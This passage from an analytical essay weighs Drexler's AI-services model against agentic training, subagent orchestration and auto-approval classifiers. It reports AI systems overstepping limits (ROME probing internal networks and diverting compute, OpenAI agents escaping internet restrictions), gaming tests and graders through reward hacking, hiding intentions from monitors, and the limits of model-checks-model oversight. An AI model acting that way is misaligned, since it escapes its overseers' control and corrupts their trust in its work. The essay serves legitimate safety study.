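Drexler expected developers to notice odd behaviour in their systems and respond to it. Anthropic noticed that approvals had become a habit, and it responded mainly by asking for fewer of them. It could instead have made the approvals work better. Salerno and colleagues recommend prompts that make the important actions stand out and show whether the user can undo them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes products that ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step, which would put the question where Claude Code's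 users already pay attention. OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, had released a similar feature within weeks of the first version of auto mode. Drexler's critics would expect this of companies under competitive pressure, although both may simply have found the same solution to the same problem.

### The checker as a service

Drexler's supporters can reasonably reply that a model that checks actions is itself a service, since it receives a proposed action, returns a verdict and stops. Drexler suggested a similar check in his 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute. He thought developers could train models to predict what people would approve of, and use them to constrain "both long-term plans and immediate actions". He also thought that predictions of people's concerns could direct their limited attention to the cases that need it. On this view, auto mode gives a job that people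 did badly to a machine that does it well, and the services model has worked as intended.

Trębacz and colleagues give a similar reason for separating the main agent from the model that reviews its actions. Developers optimise the main agent to finish the user's task, which pushes it to treat approval as another obstacle. The reviewing model only has to decide whether an action should go ahead. This is close to Drexler's idea of having one system find faults in another's proposals.

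Drexler wanted the critics to be varied, but both companies use their own models as critics. At launch, a version of Claude checked Claude, and a version of GPT checked Codex. Models with similar training may miss the same problems. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions, and that OpenAI needs other kinds of monitoring for that.

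Predicting a person's approval is also different from having it. Drexler noted that a model of approval can account for an action's intended consequences but may fail on unintended ones that nobody could predict. He thought the criteria might be fairly simple for a self-driving car but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. A classifier that works well for file deletions may therefore work poorly as the same default spreads to other tasks.

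The reply also concerns only one part of the system. The classifier performs a bounded task, but its purpose is to let Claude continue without human approval. When Anthropic added it, no component acquired a new goal, but the system as a whole could choose and carry out many more steps by itself, so a service increased system-level agency. The classifier would not flag this change, because it checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, and a long series of harmless steps towards a goal is none of these.

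## Training that teaches the component models to pursue goals

Drexler's picture of AI services assumes that people build larger systems from parts that each do a bounded job, so any agency comes from how the parts are combined. In agentic reinforcement learning, a model takes many steps with tools and developers reward the result. This training may put some of the agency into the parts themselves. For example, Anthropic trained the model in Claude Code to finish long tasks. Switching every approval prompt back on would return some decisions to users, but it would not change the model.

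### From a task to an update

In *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey of more than 500 works, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) contrast agentic training with an older kind. In the older kind, the model writes one response to a prompt, a person or program scores it, and the episode ends. In agentic training, the model works in an environment that it can only partly observe and that changes as it acts. Besides writing text, it can also, for example, search the web or change a file.

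*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, divides the training of a coding agent called ROME into three stages. One task might be to repair a checkout form that rejects German postcodes.

1. In the *rollout*, the model receives the task, some tools and a copy of the website's code inside a sandbox. It takes an action, such as opening a file, and gets back an observation, in this case the file's contents. The exchange continues for many turns until the attempt ends. The full record of actions and observations is a *trajectory*.
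2. In the reward stage, a program tests the repaired form and scores the whole trajectory, for example 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.
3. In the training stage, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that actions from high-scoring trajectories become more likely. The updated model then makes the next attempts.

The aim is to find the weights that give the highest expected reward:

J(θ) = E[R(τ)], where τ ~ π_θ

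Here θ stands for the model's weights, π_θ for how a model with those weights chooses its actions, τ for a trajectory and R(τ) for its reward. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) uses this form, which counts only the final reward. Zhang and colleagues give a more general form that adds up rewards along the way and multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward after 100 steps is worth about 37% of an immediate one. In both versions, how the model reaches the result matters only if the developers build that into the reward.

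### Eight attempts at one repair

Many developers calculate the update with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a common foundation of agentic reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of the group. An attempt with reward rᵢ gets a number called its *advantage*:

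Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where r̄ is the group's mean reward and σ is its standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary.

Suppose two of eight repairs pass the tests. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The algorithm uses these advantages as multipliers, making the actions in the two successful attempts more likely and the actions in the six failed ones less likely by a smaller amount.

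The multipliers depend on how hard the task is for the model:

| Successes out of eight | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the task because the scores don't differ. A lone success gets the largest boost, +2.65. This is useful when the model has found a clever repair, but if the task is almost impossible to do honestly and one attempt passes by using a trick, the trick gets the same boost.

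GRPO was designed for single answers. According to *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026), developers can readily extend it to long tasks, but every step of an attempt then gets the same advantage. Choosing the right tool, for example, earns as much credit as tidying up the output. *ProAS* (2026) calls this the "dilemma of uniform credit assignment". The problem matters more for agents because their attempts are so long. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a reasoning problem takes one turn and roughly 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. An agent's attempt can take more than 100 turns and up to a million tokens.

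If one of the two successful repairs also deleted the code that checks customers' addresses, the deletion would get the same +1.73 as the repair. *TRIAGE* (2026) argues that a harmful step should not get credit for a successful attempt, and that a useful step should not take the full penalty for a failed one.

Over many attempts, some of these errors cancel out. If the deletion has no effect on the tests, it will turn up in failed attempts too. One success and three failures give it 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, which is about zero. But if deleting the address checks makes the tests pass, the deletion will appear mostly in successes, and training will reinforce it each time. The algorithm can't distinguish the helpful steps the shopkeeper would object to from the other helpful steps unless her objections affect the reward.

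*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward hacking* as using shortcuts to improve a stand-in for the real goal instead of solving the intended task. Here the real goal is a working form, and the tests are the stand-in.

Researchers have developed more precise ways to assign credit. ROME's developers assign it to chunks of interaction, and another method compares actions that the model took from the same situation. These methods can avoid rewarding irrelevant steps in a successful attempt. They are less effective against shortcuts that work, because those shortcuts did earn the reward. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments in gridworlds, which are simple simulated environments used to study unwanted behaviour. It describes reward hacking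 as a structural consequence of training capable models on imperfect stand-ins for the intended goal, and suggests that better credit assignment may not be enough to fix it.

### Persistence inside the part

None of this requires a model to have goals that outlast its task. Every attempt ends, which is why Shah's summary of Drexler's report counted agents trained in separate episodes as services. Training gives the model that repairs the checkout form no reason to care about the form next week.

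Within an attempt, however, the training favours models that keep going. A repair that takes 60 turns will probably run into missing files, failed commands and misleading error messages. A model scores zero if it gives up at the first of these, but it may score if it tries another route. It also scores zero if it stops to ask the shopkeeper a question, unless the developers have simulated a shopkeeper who can answer. ROME's developers added simulated users to some tasks. They also collected successful trajectories for the model to learn from, and they list recovering from partial failure, undoing mistakes and changing plans among the behaviours that trajectories contain.

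This persistence is in the model's weights, so every product that uses the model has it. The bicycle firm could not remove it by restoring its old settings. Without tools, the model could only write about ways around an obstacle, but a short loop of code is enough to reconnect the tools.

The services model doesn't rule out component models that have learned to pursue goals, but it is less reassuring if they are common. A planner that was rewarded in training for getting results despite obstacles may treat the customer's own precautions as obstacles in its plans.

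### Drexler's answer

By 2019, when Drexler considered reinforcement learning at length, it had already produced striking results in games and robot movement. He accepted that it tends to produce systems whose inner workings people can't easily follow, but he expected developers to use it to improve separate services, not to train one such system to do everything.

Developers have since found it worthwhile to train one model on many kinds of task. ROME, for instance, learned from a simulated online shop, simulated file systems, billing systems and a large collection of programming problems. A habit the model picks up in one kind of work could therefore show up in another, though this doesn't make ROME an AGI agent in Drexler's sense.

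Drexler's other argument has held up better. He distinguishes the developers, the training system and the model it produces, and points out that people often confuse the last two. Reward is information the training system uses to adjust the model, and the model need not value it or try to get it. As evidence, he cites research that trained one system to play several Atari games. The researchers could not add up scores from different games as if they were amounts of money, and had to keep rescaling them to make them useful for training.

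The arithmetic of GRPO supports his view. GRPO scores each attempt relative to the others in its group, so the same reward of 1 becomes +2.65 in one group and +0.38 in another. The model does not receive these numbers, and when it later runs in the shopkeeper's program, it usually gets no reward.

But a model can have troublesome habits without seeking reward. If deleting the address checks made tests pass during training, the model may delete checks later because training made that more likely. Drexler calls tendencies "tropisms" when they arise from local incentives without any person or system planning them. His example is that being useful is the best way for software to avoid being scrapped. A tendency to get around obstacles could arise similarly, and it would matter little to the shopkeeper whether the model also sought reward.

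Drexler recognised that this kind of training could be dangerous. He described a system with internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts, which might discover that it could profit from a bet against a company by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. He also noted that the separation between developers, training system and model gives people ways to keep control, but that these do not prevent accidents.

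*Framework for a Hypercapable World* treats goal pursuit as a skill that models apply to tasks, and describes it as a learned pattern that the context activates. In it, Drexler writes that developers do not optimise models for "persistence", meaning the model's own survival.

Agentic training does reward persistence with a task, which is different from seeking survival but can overlap with it. If something would interrupt an attempt before the tests pass, a model scores higher by avoiding the interruption, even though nobody made survival part of the objective. How often this happens depends on whether the training environment contains interruptions that a model can avoid, and on whether developers penalise it for doing so.

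### Long tasks and "wanting"

Shah thought in 2019 that Drexler had paid too little attention to this kind of training. In his exchange with Wei Dai, he said that existing techniques produced systems that optimised only over a limited period, and that he couldn't see how those techniques would produce very long-term planning. The one concrete route he found somewhat plausible was powerful reinforcement learning in a very complex environment, which might produce an agent that plans far ahead because the environment rewards only that kind of planning.

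Two years later Shah held this view more strongly. Drexler had stressed that learning and doing are separate, which suggests that developers could watch a system acquire a dangerous skill. Shah replied that a system wouldn't have to learn to take over the world by repeatedly trying and failing. It could make a plan, read up on the subjects the plan required, and act only when it was confident of success.

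In 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued more generally that language models' lack of wants and their weakness at long tasks were more or less the same fact. He was replying to people who had begun to say that the models had turned out not to want anything, and that those who had predicted agents should admit their mistake.

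He uses "want" to describe behaviour and makes no claim about what happens inside a system. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to talk about its goals.

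According to this argument, nobody can plan a long task completely beforehand, because the world is too large and surprising. To succeed, a system has to notice what has gone wrong, find a way past it and return to the same target. If it changed targets after each setback, it would rarely reach the original one. So a system that is good at long tasks will behave as if it wanted things, and more so as its ability grows.

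Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that a system may end up pursuing a different target from the one its developers trained it on. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans came to want things like good food, warmth and their friends' admiration, and they invented birth control to avoid having children. A system that had learned to overcome obstacles in general might treat people trying to shut it down as another obstacle.

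Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that Soares was using two meanings of "want". If a model proposes good ways to get X whenever someone asks for X, and adapts them when obstacles appear, then connecting it to tools would make it want X in the behavioural sense. But the user could make it want Y by changing the prompt. Arguments about dangerous AI depend on people being unable to control what a system wants, and a system's ability to do long tasks doesn't by itself imply that they can't control it. Another participant gave the example of a chess program, which plans many moves ahead but does nothing to stop a person from tipping over the board.

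Soares's first claim describes agentic training well, because the training rewards returning to the target after a setback. Models that have had a lot of this training can do much longer tasks. Christiano's objection shows that this is compatible with Drexler's view of goals as skills that a prompt calls up. The important disagreement is about Soares's second claim. If he is right, training should produce behaviour that wasn't requested in the prompt and can't easily be switched off by prompting.

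### Actions that no task called for

ROME's developers found some behaviour of this kind by accident. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported security violations coming from their training servers, and they first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs, so the developers compared the firewall's timestamps with their own records. The suspicious traffic coincided with particular attempts in which the model was using tools and running code.

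The model had tried to reach parts of the company's internal network, opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted computing power to an unrelated purpose. *Let It Flow* reports that these actions were neither requested in the prompts nor required for the tasks, and calls them "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning.

This is good evidence that a model took unrequested actions during training, because independent records from the firewall and the training system match, but it is much weaker evidence about the cause. The report doesn't say how many attempts there were or whether the actions raised the model's reward, and it doesn't compare the model with a version trained without reinforcement learning. An "instrumental" action normally serves some further goal, and if the tasks did not require these actions, it is unclear what goal they served.

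Training can reinforce only what a model has already done, so the first unrequested action must have had another source, perhaps the text the model originally learned from or a general habit of trying things out. ROME was not an exceptionally strong model. It fixed 57.4% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, far fewer than the best models do now, so unrequested actions don't seem to require the highest levels of ability.

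OpenAI had a comparable problem in September 2026. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) reports that an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company had already improved its security after an earlier incident, but the improvements were insufficient. A chatbot could be useful for many tasks, so getting around the restrictions to reach one fits Soares's description of a system removing an obstacle better than ROME's actions do.

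The developers responded in both cases, as Drexler expected. ROME's team sorted the problems into categories, built training tasks with tempting but unsafe shortcuts, and added examples of how to complete such tasks safely. However, the team's first warning came from the firewall, not from its training data, and a model's score can keep rising while it does things nobody wants.

### Learning to cheat

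Reward hacking is easier to study because researchers can plant a flaw and see whether the model learns to exploit it. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four such scenarios. In all four, models consistently learned to exploit the flaw during standard reinforcement learning, without being told to cheat. In one, models had to submit code to an automatic grader, and they learned to change the score instead of solving the problem.

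MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes reasoning that OpenAI models wrote during training. In one passage, a model considers how to make a check succeed whatever the input. In another, a model decides to skip the real work where the tests won't detect it, ending with "Let's hack." Reading such passages can help developers find flaws in their tests. Penalising models for writing them is riskier, because OpenAI found in earlier research that models punished for mentioning cheating learn to hide their intentions.

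In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack the reward in the company's real training environments, by cheating on coding tests, also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Outsiders could not check this directly because they had neither Claude's weights nor the details of its training.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) therefore repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four freely available models, two from the Olmo family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. They used an improved version of GRPO to train the models on programming problems in an environment with three deliberate weaknesses. Most of the reward came from passing the tests.

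In the first version of the experiment, the researchers described the three weaknesses in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway under most training settings. In the second version, the prompts didn't mention the weaknesses. Instead, the researchers had trained the models on about 70,000 artificial documents describing them, such as blog posts and news articles. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

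The wider misbehaviour was much less regular. Golechha and colleagues averaged the rate of misaligned answers over six tests. The worst models in their first version averaged 4.0% to 6.4%, and the Olmo models in the second version averaged 5.7% to 12.8%. Most of the Olmo models' misaligned answers came from one test, which checked whether a model would frame a colleague. One run of the smaller Olmo model did so 65% of the time, while a second run, which differed only in its random starting point, did so 39% of the time.

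Other comparisons make the link between cheating and wider misbehaviour less certain. When the researchers repeated the training with the weaknesses removed, the smaller Olmo model still became slightly more misaligned. The artificial documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompts that described the weaknesses, the largest model learned to cheat, but its misalignment fell. They also examined most models just after cheating had peaked, so the rates do not describe a typical moment in training.

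The first version of the experiment bears directly on the dispute between Soares and Christiano. Training rewarded the models for something other than what the prompt specified, and they learned to follow the reward. A user can't rely on changing the prompt to change a model's behaviour if training has taught the model to ignore that part of the prompt. But the models learned a way of passing tests, which is far from a goal that lasts from one task to the next. The evidence for that kind of goal is much weaker, and the inconsistent results on wider misbehaviour add little to it.

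Inspecting a system's plans, as Shah suggests, works only if the plans match what the system does. In another result, a model sometimes worked honestly towards a solution in its written reasoning, then cheated anyway. In one comparison, this happened more often when the training penalised the model heavily for moving away from its original behaviour.

Developers can also reduce reward hacking at its source. ROME's team filters its training examples in four stages, including checks by human experts, because bad tests can teach a model to exploit the grader. Deng and colleagues found that cheating runs change a model's weights in different directions from clean runs. They restricted the updates to the directions seen in clean runs, which delayed the shortcuts on mathematical problems and better preserved the model's performance. These results give some support to Drexler's view of reward hacking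 as an engineering problem. But Deng and colleagues' method delayed the shortcuts rather than preventing them, and it requires someone to identify which runs are clean.

### What the laboratories choose

AI companies say openly that they want models that act. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, collects some of their announcements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year, and Microsoft devoted its 2025 developer conference to an "age of AI agents". ROME's name stands for "ROME is Obviously an Agentic ModEl". Zhang and colleagues define agentic reinforcement learning partly by its ability to give models autonomous skills such as planning and tool use. The same methods can train a model to start and direct subagents. When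 this training produces a persistent model, that is the result the developers intended.

In the supplement, Soares and Yudkowsky point out that neither Anthropic nor its users had asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to cheat on programming tasks. Yet Anthropic acknowledged in the model's documentation that it sometimes wrote code to return the answers needed to pass a test, or changed the test. Soares and Yudkowsky conclude that the available training methods reward models for whatever cheating they can get away with. This is true when a test is flawed, though developers can find and fix many flaws. A company that knows about the problem and trains its next model on imperfect tests is in the position of Carlsmith's carpenter, because it foresees the cheating without wanting it.

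ROME's unrequested actions are harder to classify. The team called them unanticipated, and nobody could have predicted those particular actions from the tasks. But Drexler had warned in 2019 about giving such systems internet access, and a team that expected trouble might have watched its network more closely from the start. Developers who have read *Let It Flow* can't call the general risk unforeseeable.

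Most people who build products on these models don't help the developers choose the training tasks and rewards. The firm behind the shopkeeper's translation program may want only a good translator, and license a general model because it is the cheapest that writes good German. The model will still have whatever persistence and bad habits it learned from repairing software. The firm could test for these traits, but it would first have to suspect that a translator might have them.

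## Models that start and direct other models

People made every change to the bicycle firm's invoice service. But when an orchestrating model starts subagents without being asked, no person decides how large the resulting system is or how its parts fit together.

### How a subagent starts

Suppose the shopkeeper asks Claude Code to get the shop ready for German customers, and mentions along the way that the prices must stay as they are. For the program, starting a subagent is one more tool call. Anthropic's documentation describes how it works:

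1. The main model writes a brief, such as "translate the 40 product pages in this folder", and requests a subagent.
2. The software starts a new instance with an empty history. The instance receives the brief, its own standing instructions, some details about the computer and usually the project's file of general rules.
3. The instance runs its own loop, with its own set of tools, until it has finished.
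4. It sends a final report to the main model. The files and search results it went through stay out of the main conversation.

The new instance does not receive the conversation, so it gets the shopkeeper's remark about prices only if the main model includes that remark in the brief. If she had written the rule in the project's file, most subagents would load it, but the built-in ones for searching and planning would not. An ordinary subagent can't ask her either, because the software removes the tool for asking the user questions. Claude Code also has a *fork*, a subagent that inherits the whole conversation, including her remark.

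### Who decides to delegate

The decision to use subagents can come from a developer, a user or a model. A developer can divide the work in advance in a workflow, and a user can ask for a particular subagent by name. In both cases a person has chosen to divide the work, so any agency that results clearly comes from that person's choice.

Claude can also decide for itself when to delegate. It compares the task with short descriptions of the available subagents and delegates if one fits. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* explains that once a user has defined a specialist, such as a security reviewer, Claude hands it matching tasks without being asked. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of models as orchestrators, treats this freedom as the mark of an "agent swarm". In a swarm, the orchestrator creates subagents as it works instead of starting with a fixed set, and chooses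 each one's role, model, tools and starting information.

Only this kind of delegation bears on accidental emergence, and in practice there is no sharp line between it and the others. In July, Willison (2026) told Claude Code to use its judgement to pick a suitable less powerful model for every coding task and run it in a subagent. Claude saved the instruction as a standing note. Willison had chosen to use subagents but let Claude choose the model for each one.

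### Training a model to delegate

Having a tool for delegation doesn't ensure that a language model delegates well. The Chinese company Moonshot AI found that a model learning to orchestrate tends to fall back on doing everything itself, which its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), calls "serial collapse". The company used reinforcement learning to address this. It trained only the orchestrator and left the subagents, which were earlier versions of the same model, unchanged. Otherwise it would have been hard to tell whether a wrong answer came from the orchestrator or a subagent.

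The reward for an attempt had three parts:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf measures how well the system did the task, r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, and r_finish rewards it for subtasks the subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two count.

Moonshot added r_finish to prevent a form of reward hacking. An orchestrator rewarded for every subagent can start dozens without dividing the task usefully, which *Kimi K2.5* calls "spurious parallelism". A model could still collect both extra rewards by assigning trivial jobs, but Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end the model was rewarded only for the quality of the result.

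The company also limited how long an attempt could take, measured in what it calls critical steps. Each stage of the work counts the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = Σ (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

If the shop has five groups of products and each takes 20 steps, one model working alone needs 100 steps. An orchestrator that spends one step starting five subagents in parallel can finish in 1 + 20 = 21. If it divides the work badly and one subagent has to take 80 steps, the job takes 81.

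This measure encourages the orchestrator to divide work evenly, but it doesn't account for the total computing power used. A hundred subagents that take 20 steps each count the same as one that takes 20 steps. Without the penalty for resource use that Drexler recommended, an orchestrator has little incentive to limit the number of subagents if extra ones might help.

Moonshot trained the model on tasks that were hard to finish one step at a time, such as searching many independent sources. The training prompts didn't include instructions to work in parallel, but the model learned to delegate because it got better results that way. As training continued, accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose. On broad searches, the finished system was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and its score for finding the right items rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. In an example from *Kimi K2.5 Creates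 Its Own Workforce*, someone asks for the top three YouTube channels in each of 100 fields. The model starts 100 subagents, one per field, and collects their findings in a spreadsheet.

Moonshot wanted a model that delegates without being told to, and designed a reward to get one, so a user who asks for that spreadsheet may end up with 100 subagents without requesting them. If the delegation is accidental for anyone, it is for the customer, who may license the model for some other purpose and overlook this tendency.

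It is less clear how other companies' models came to delegate. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, found that K2.5 was the only industrial system in its collection whose makers openly described training the orchestrator this way. Moonshot reported that K2.5 could direct up to 100 subagents over 1,500 steps, and that its successor, K2.6, could direct up to 300 over 4,000.

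Anthropic has reported a much smaller benefit than Moonshot. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design*, letting Claude Opus 4.6 start subagents improved its results by 2.8% over the best attempts by a single agent on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Anthropic also seems to have made later models less likely to start subagents. According to a guide from the software vendor Miraflow, Opus 4.7 starts fewer by default, and Enterprise DNA's *A Reddit user found a hardcoded instruction* relays a report that Opus 5 came with an instruction not to start them by default. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither gives Anthropic's reasons.

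If they are right, delegation is a tendency that a developer can notice and reduce, as Drexler would expect. A business could also change how much its system delegates just by replacing one version of a model with the next.

### One request, 31 instances

Suppose the model that receives the shopkeeper's request starts five subagents, and each of these starts five more. The total is 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 instances. If every instance starts b others and this continues for d levels, the total is

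N = 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ = (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1) / (b − 1)

With b = 5 and d = 2, this gives (125 − 1) / 4 = 31 instances. The shopkeeper approved only the first. Models wrote the briefs for the other 30, and 25 of those briefs came from models that had worked from a brief and had never seen her request.

Claude Code's default settings allow one more level than this, because subagents can start others up to three layers below the main conversation. If each instance above the lowest layer started five, there would be 156 instances in total. The software normally blocks new subagents while 20 are running, but Anthropic sets no limit on the total over a session. Users can change both the depth limit and the limit of 20, and can turn nesting off.

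Instructions can also get lost at each handover. Suppose the models are fairly careful, and any model that knows the rule on prices includes it in 95% of the briefs it writes. On average, 0.25 of the five subagents on the first level won't receive the rule. For a subagent on the second level to receive it, the rule has to be included in two briefs in a row, which happens 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time, so about 2.4 of the 25 won't receive it. On average, between two and three of the 30 subagents would then be working on the shop without knowing that the prices must not change.

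A user who approves only the first instance has not approved everything the others do. In manual mode, a subagent's permission requests appear in the main session, labelled with the subagent's name. If each of the 31 instances asks ten times, the shopkeeper has to answer 310 requests. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands suggests that she would probably miss a dangerous one among so many. Proxify's *subagent patterns*, a guide for developers, warns that interruptions for every subagent action defeat the purpose of running subagents in parallel. Delegation therefore gives people another reason to switch to auto-approval.

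Permissions also carry over between subagents and the main conversation. If the shopkeeper answers one subagent's prompt by allowing an action for the rest of the session, that permission applies throughout the session, including in the main conversation. When the main conversation is in auto mode, its subagents run in auto mode too, even those defined with a stricter setting.

Some safeguards handle large numbers of instances better than people do, and can cover 31 as thoroughly as one. In auto mode, the classifier checks subagents' actions under the same rules as the main model's. For most subagents, it also reviews the work and the final report before the main model receives them. The software labels each report as the subagent's own words, so a claim in it that something was approved doesn't carry the user's authority. But these checks don't replace the shopkeeper's knowledge of what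 she wanted, and a changed price may look like an ordinary edit.

### Ten thousand agents

The largest well-documented example so far is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 its agents proved that a fluid starting at rest can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time under a smooth outside force, which settled one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and took about 88 hours. A second model then spent 17 hours putting the proof into a form a computer could check.

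The agents working on this problem exchanged 2.7 million messages in 88 hours, an average of between eight and nine every second, which is far more than any team of people could follow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated the computing cost at several million dollars. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the output for all the problems OpenAI attempted would cost $15 million at the public prices of GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model than the one that found the proof.

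OpenAI's staff set the overall structure. They chose the problems and had some groups try to prove that the flow always stays smooth while others tried to disprove it. After a group of nearly 100 agents unexpectedly solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then had Codex gather the most useful ideas from each group and used these to prompt the others. The winning group had received such guidance.

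This looks a lot like the "agency architectures" that Drexler proposes. Somebody decided how many agents to run and paid for them. It is less clear how the agents organised themselves within a group, because OpenAI says only that they could communicate with one another. People made the large decisions, but the agents made at least some of the small ones in messages that nobody could have read as they were sent.

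This mattered little for the result itself, because a program can check a formal proof line by line, and a mathematician then has to confirm only that the statement it proves is the one people wanted. The shopkeeper has no such checker. Every page of a German website can load correctly while the site lists a delivery time that the shop can't meet, and she would have to read the pages to find out. A proof checker examines only the finished proof, so OpenAI had to rely on monitoring and isolation to control what the agents did while they looked for it.

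### Whether tasks divide

Ngo's doubt that complex tasks divide neatly came largely from thinking about his own work. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested division by giving the same tasks to single models and to four kinds of team. In the first kind, the members worked separately and a program joined their results. In the second, an orchestrator directed the members. In the third, they discussed the task as equals, and the fourth combined an orchestrator with some discussion. The researchers kept the tools, prompts and total computing budget equal, and tried 260 combinations of model, team and type of task.

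The results depended mostly on the task. The table gives the average change in performance when a team replaced a single model, from the worst kind of team to the best:

| Type of task | Change with a team |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Searching the web | −35% to +9% |
| Common office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Repairing software | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

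Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because it draws on many sources, which they can examine at the same time. A single model worked through the sources one after another and did not get far enough. Its average score was 0.349, compared with 0.631 for a team with an orchestrator.

In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a wall from a stone called diorite, a single model looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team with an orchestrator had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although the recipe took no time to find and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the team used up its budget on messages.

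Checks by an orchestrator helped contain mistakes. Teams whose members worked separately multiplied errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams under an orchestrator, by one measure based on the extra work that coordination failures caused. The effect on finished tasks was far smaller, with teams failing roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single models.

Kim and colleagues also found that a team of models usually did worse than a single model once the single model could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. Single models have improved a lot since then, and the best now do so well on SWE-bench Verified that a team can add almost nothing. This fits Shah's prediction that single systems would gradually take over tasks from combinations of services.

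Researchers imposed the teams in these experiments, so the results don't show how well a model chooses when to divide a task. A sensible orchestrator would have left the diorite wall to a single agent. The teams also had to share the same computing budget that a single model could use alone, whereas a company that wants an answer quickly can buy more computing power. The software results are less precise than the others because the researchers tried only 20 faults with each combination.

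Later work is similarly mixed. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that the benefits of adding agents can level off or reverse as their number grows, because agents repeat one another's work, reason too similarly and need more coordination. *SwarmResearch* (2026) compares an orchestrator and its subagents with another multi-agent system on 15 open-ended problems. The orchestrator's team did better on ten and equally well on two. This comparison is evidence about how to organise a team, but it doesn't test whether a team does better than one model.

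*SwarmResearch* also describes an orchestrator that only chose which earlier solution the next subagent should start from. It could not write briefs or suggest ideas. MiniMax-M2.5, the model that did the subagents' work, struggled even with this choice, so the researchers gave it to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ngo expected the "overseer" that combines services to need a broad understanding of the world, and this result fits that expectation. But the experiment also shows that designers can let a model choose what to try next without giving it the power to direct everything, which is how Drexler would want to build an overseer.

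In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo accepts that advanced AI might consist of modules. He objects to the requirement that people specify, or even be able to understand, what each module does and how the modules connect. He expects systems that learn their own division of labour to outperform any that people could design or understand. He thinks Drexler's model needs this requirement, because without it each lobe of the human brain could be called a service.

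Kimi K2.5 partly fits both Ngo's and Drexler's views. As Ngo expected, it learned how to divide tasks instead of following a plan that people had written. But this kind of orchestrator assigns subtasks in words, so anyone who opens the records can see what each subagent was supposed to do. That readability is the part of Drexler's model that matters most for safety, and it has lasted so far. Moonshot's reward measures results and speed but not whether a person could follow the instructions, so it does nothing to keep them readable.

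### Bounded delegation or growing reach

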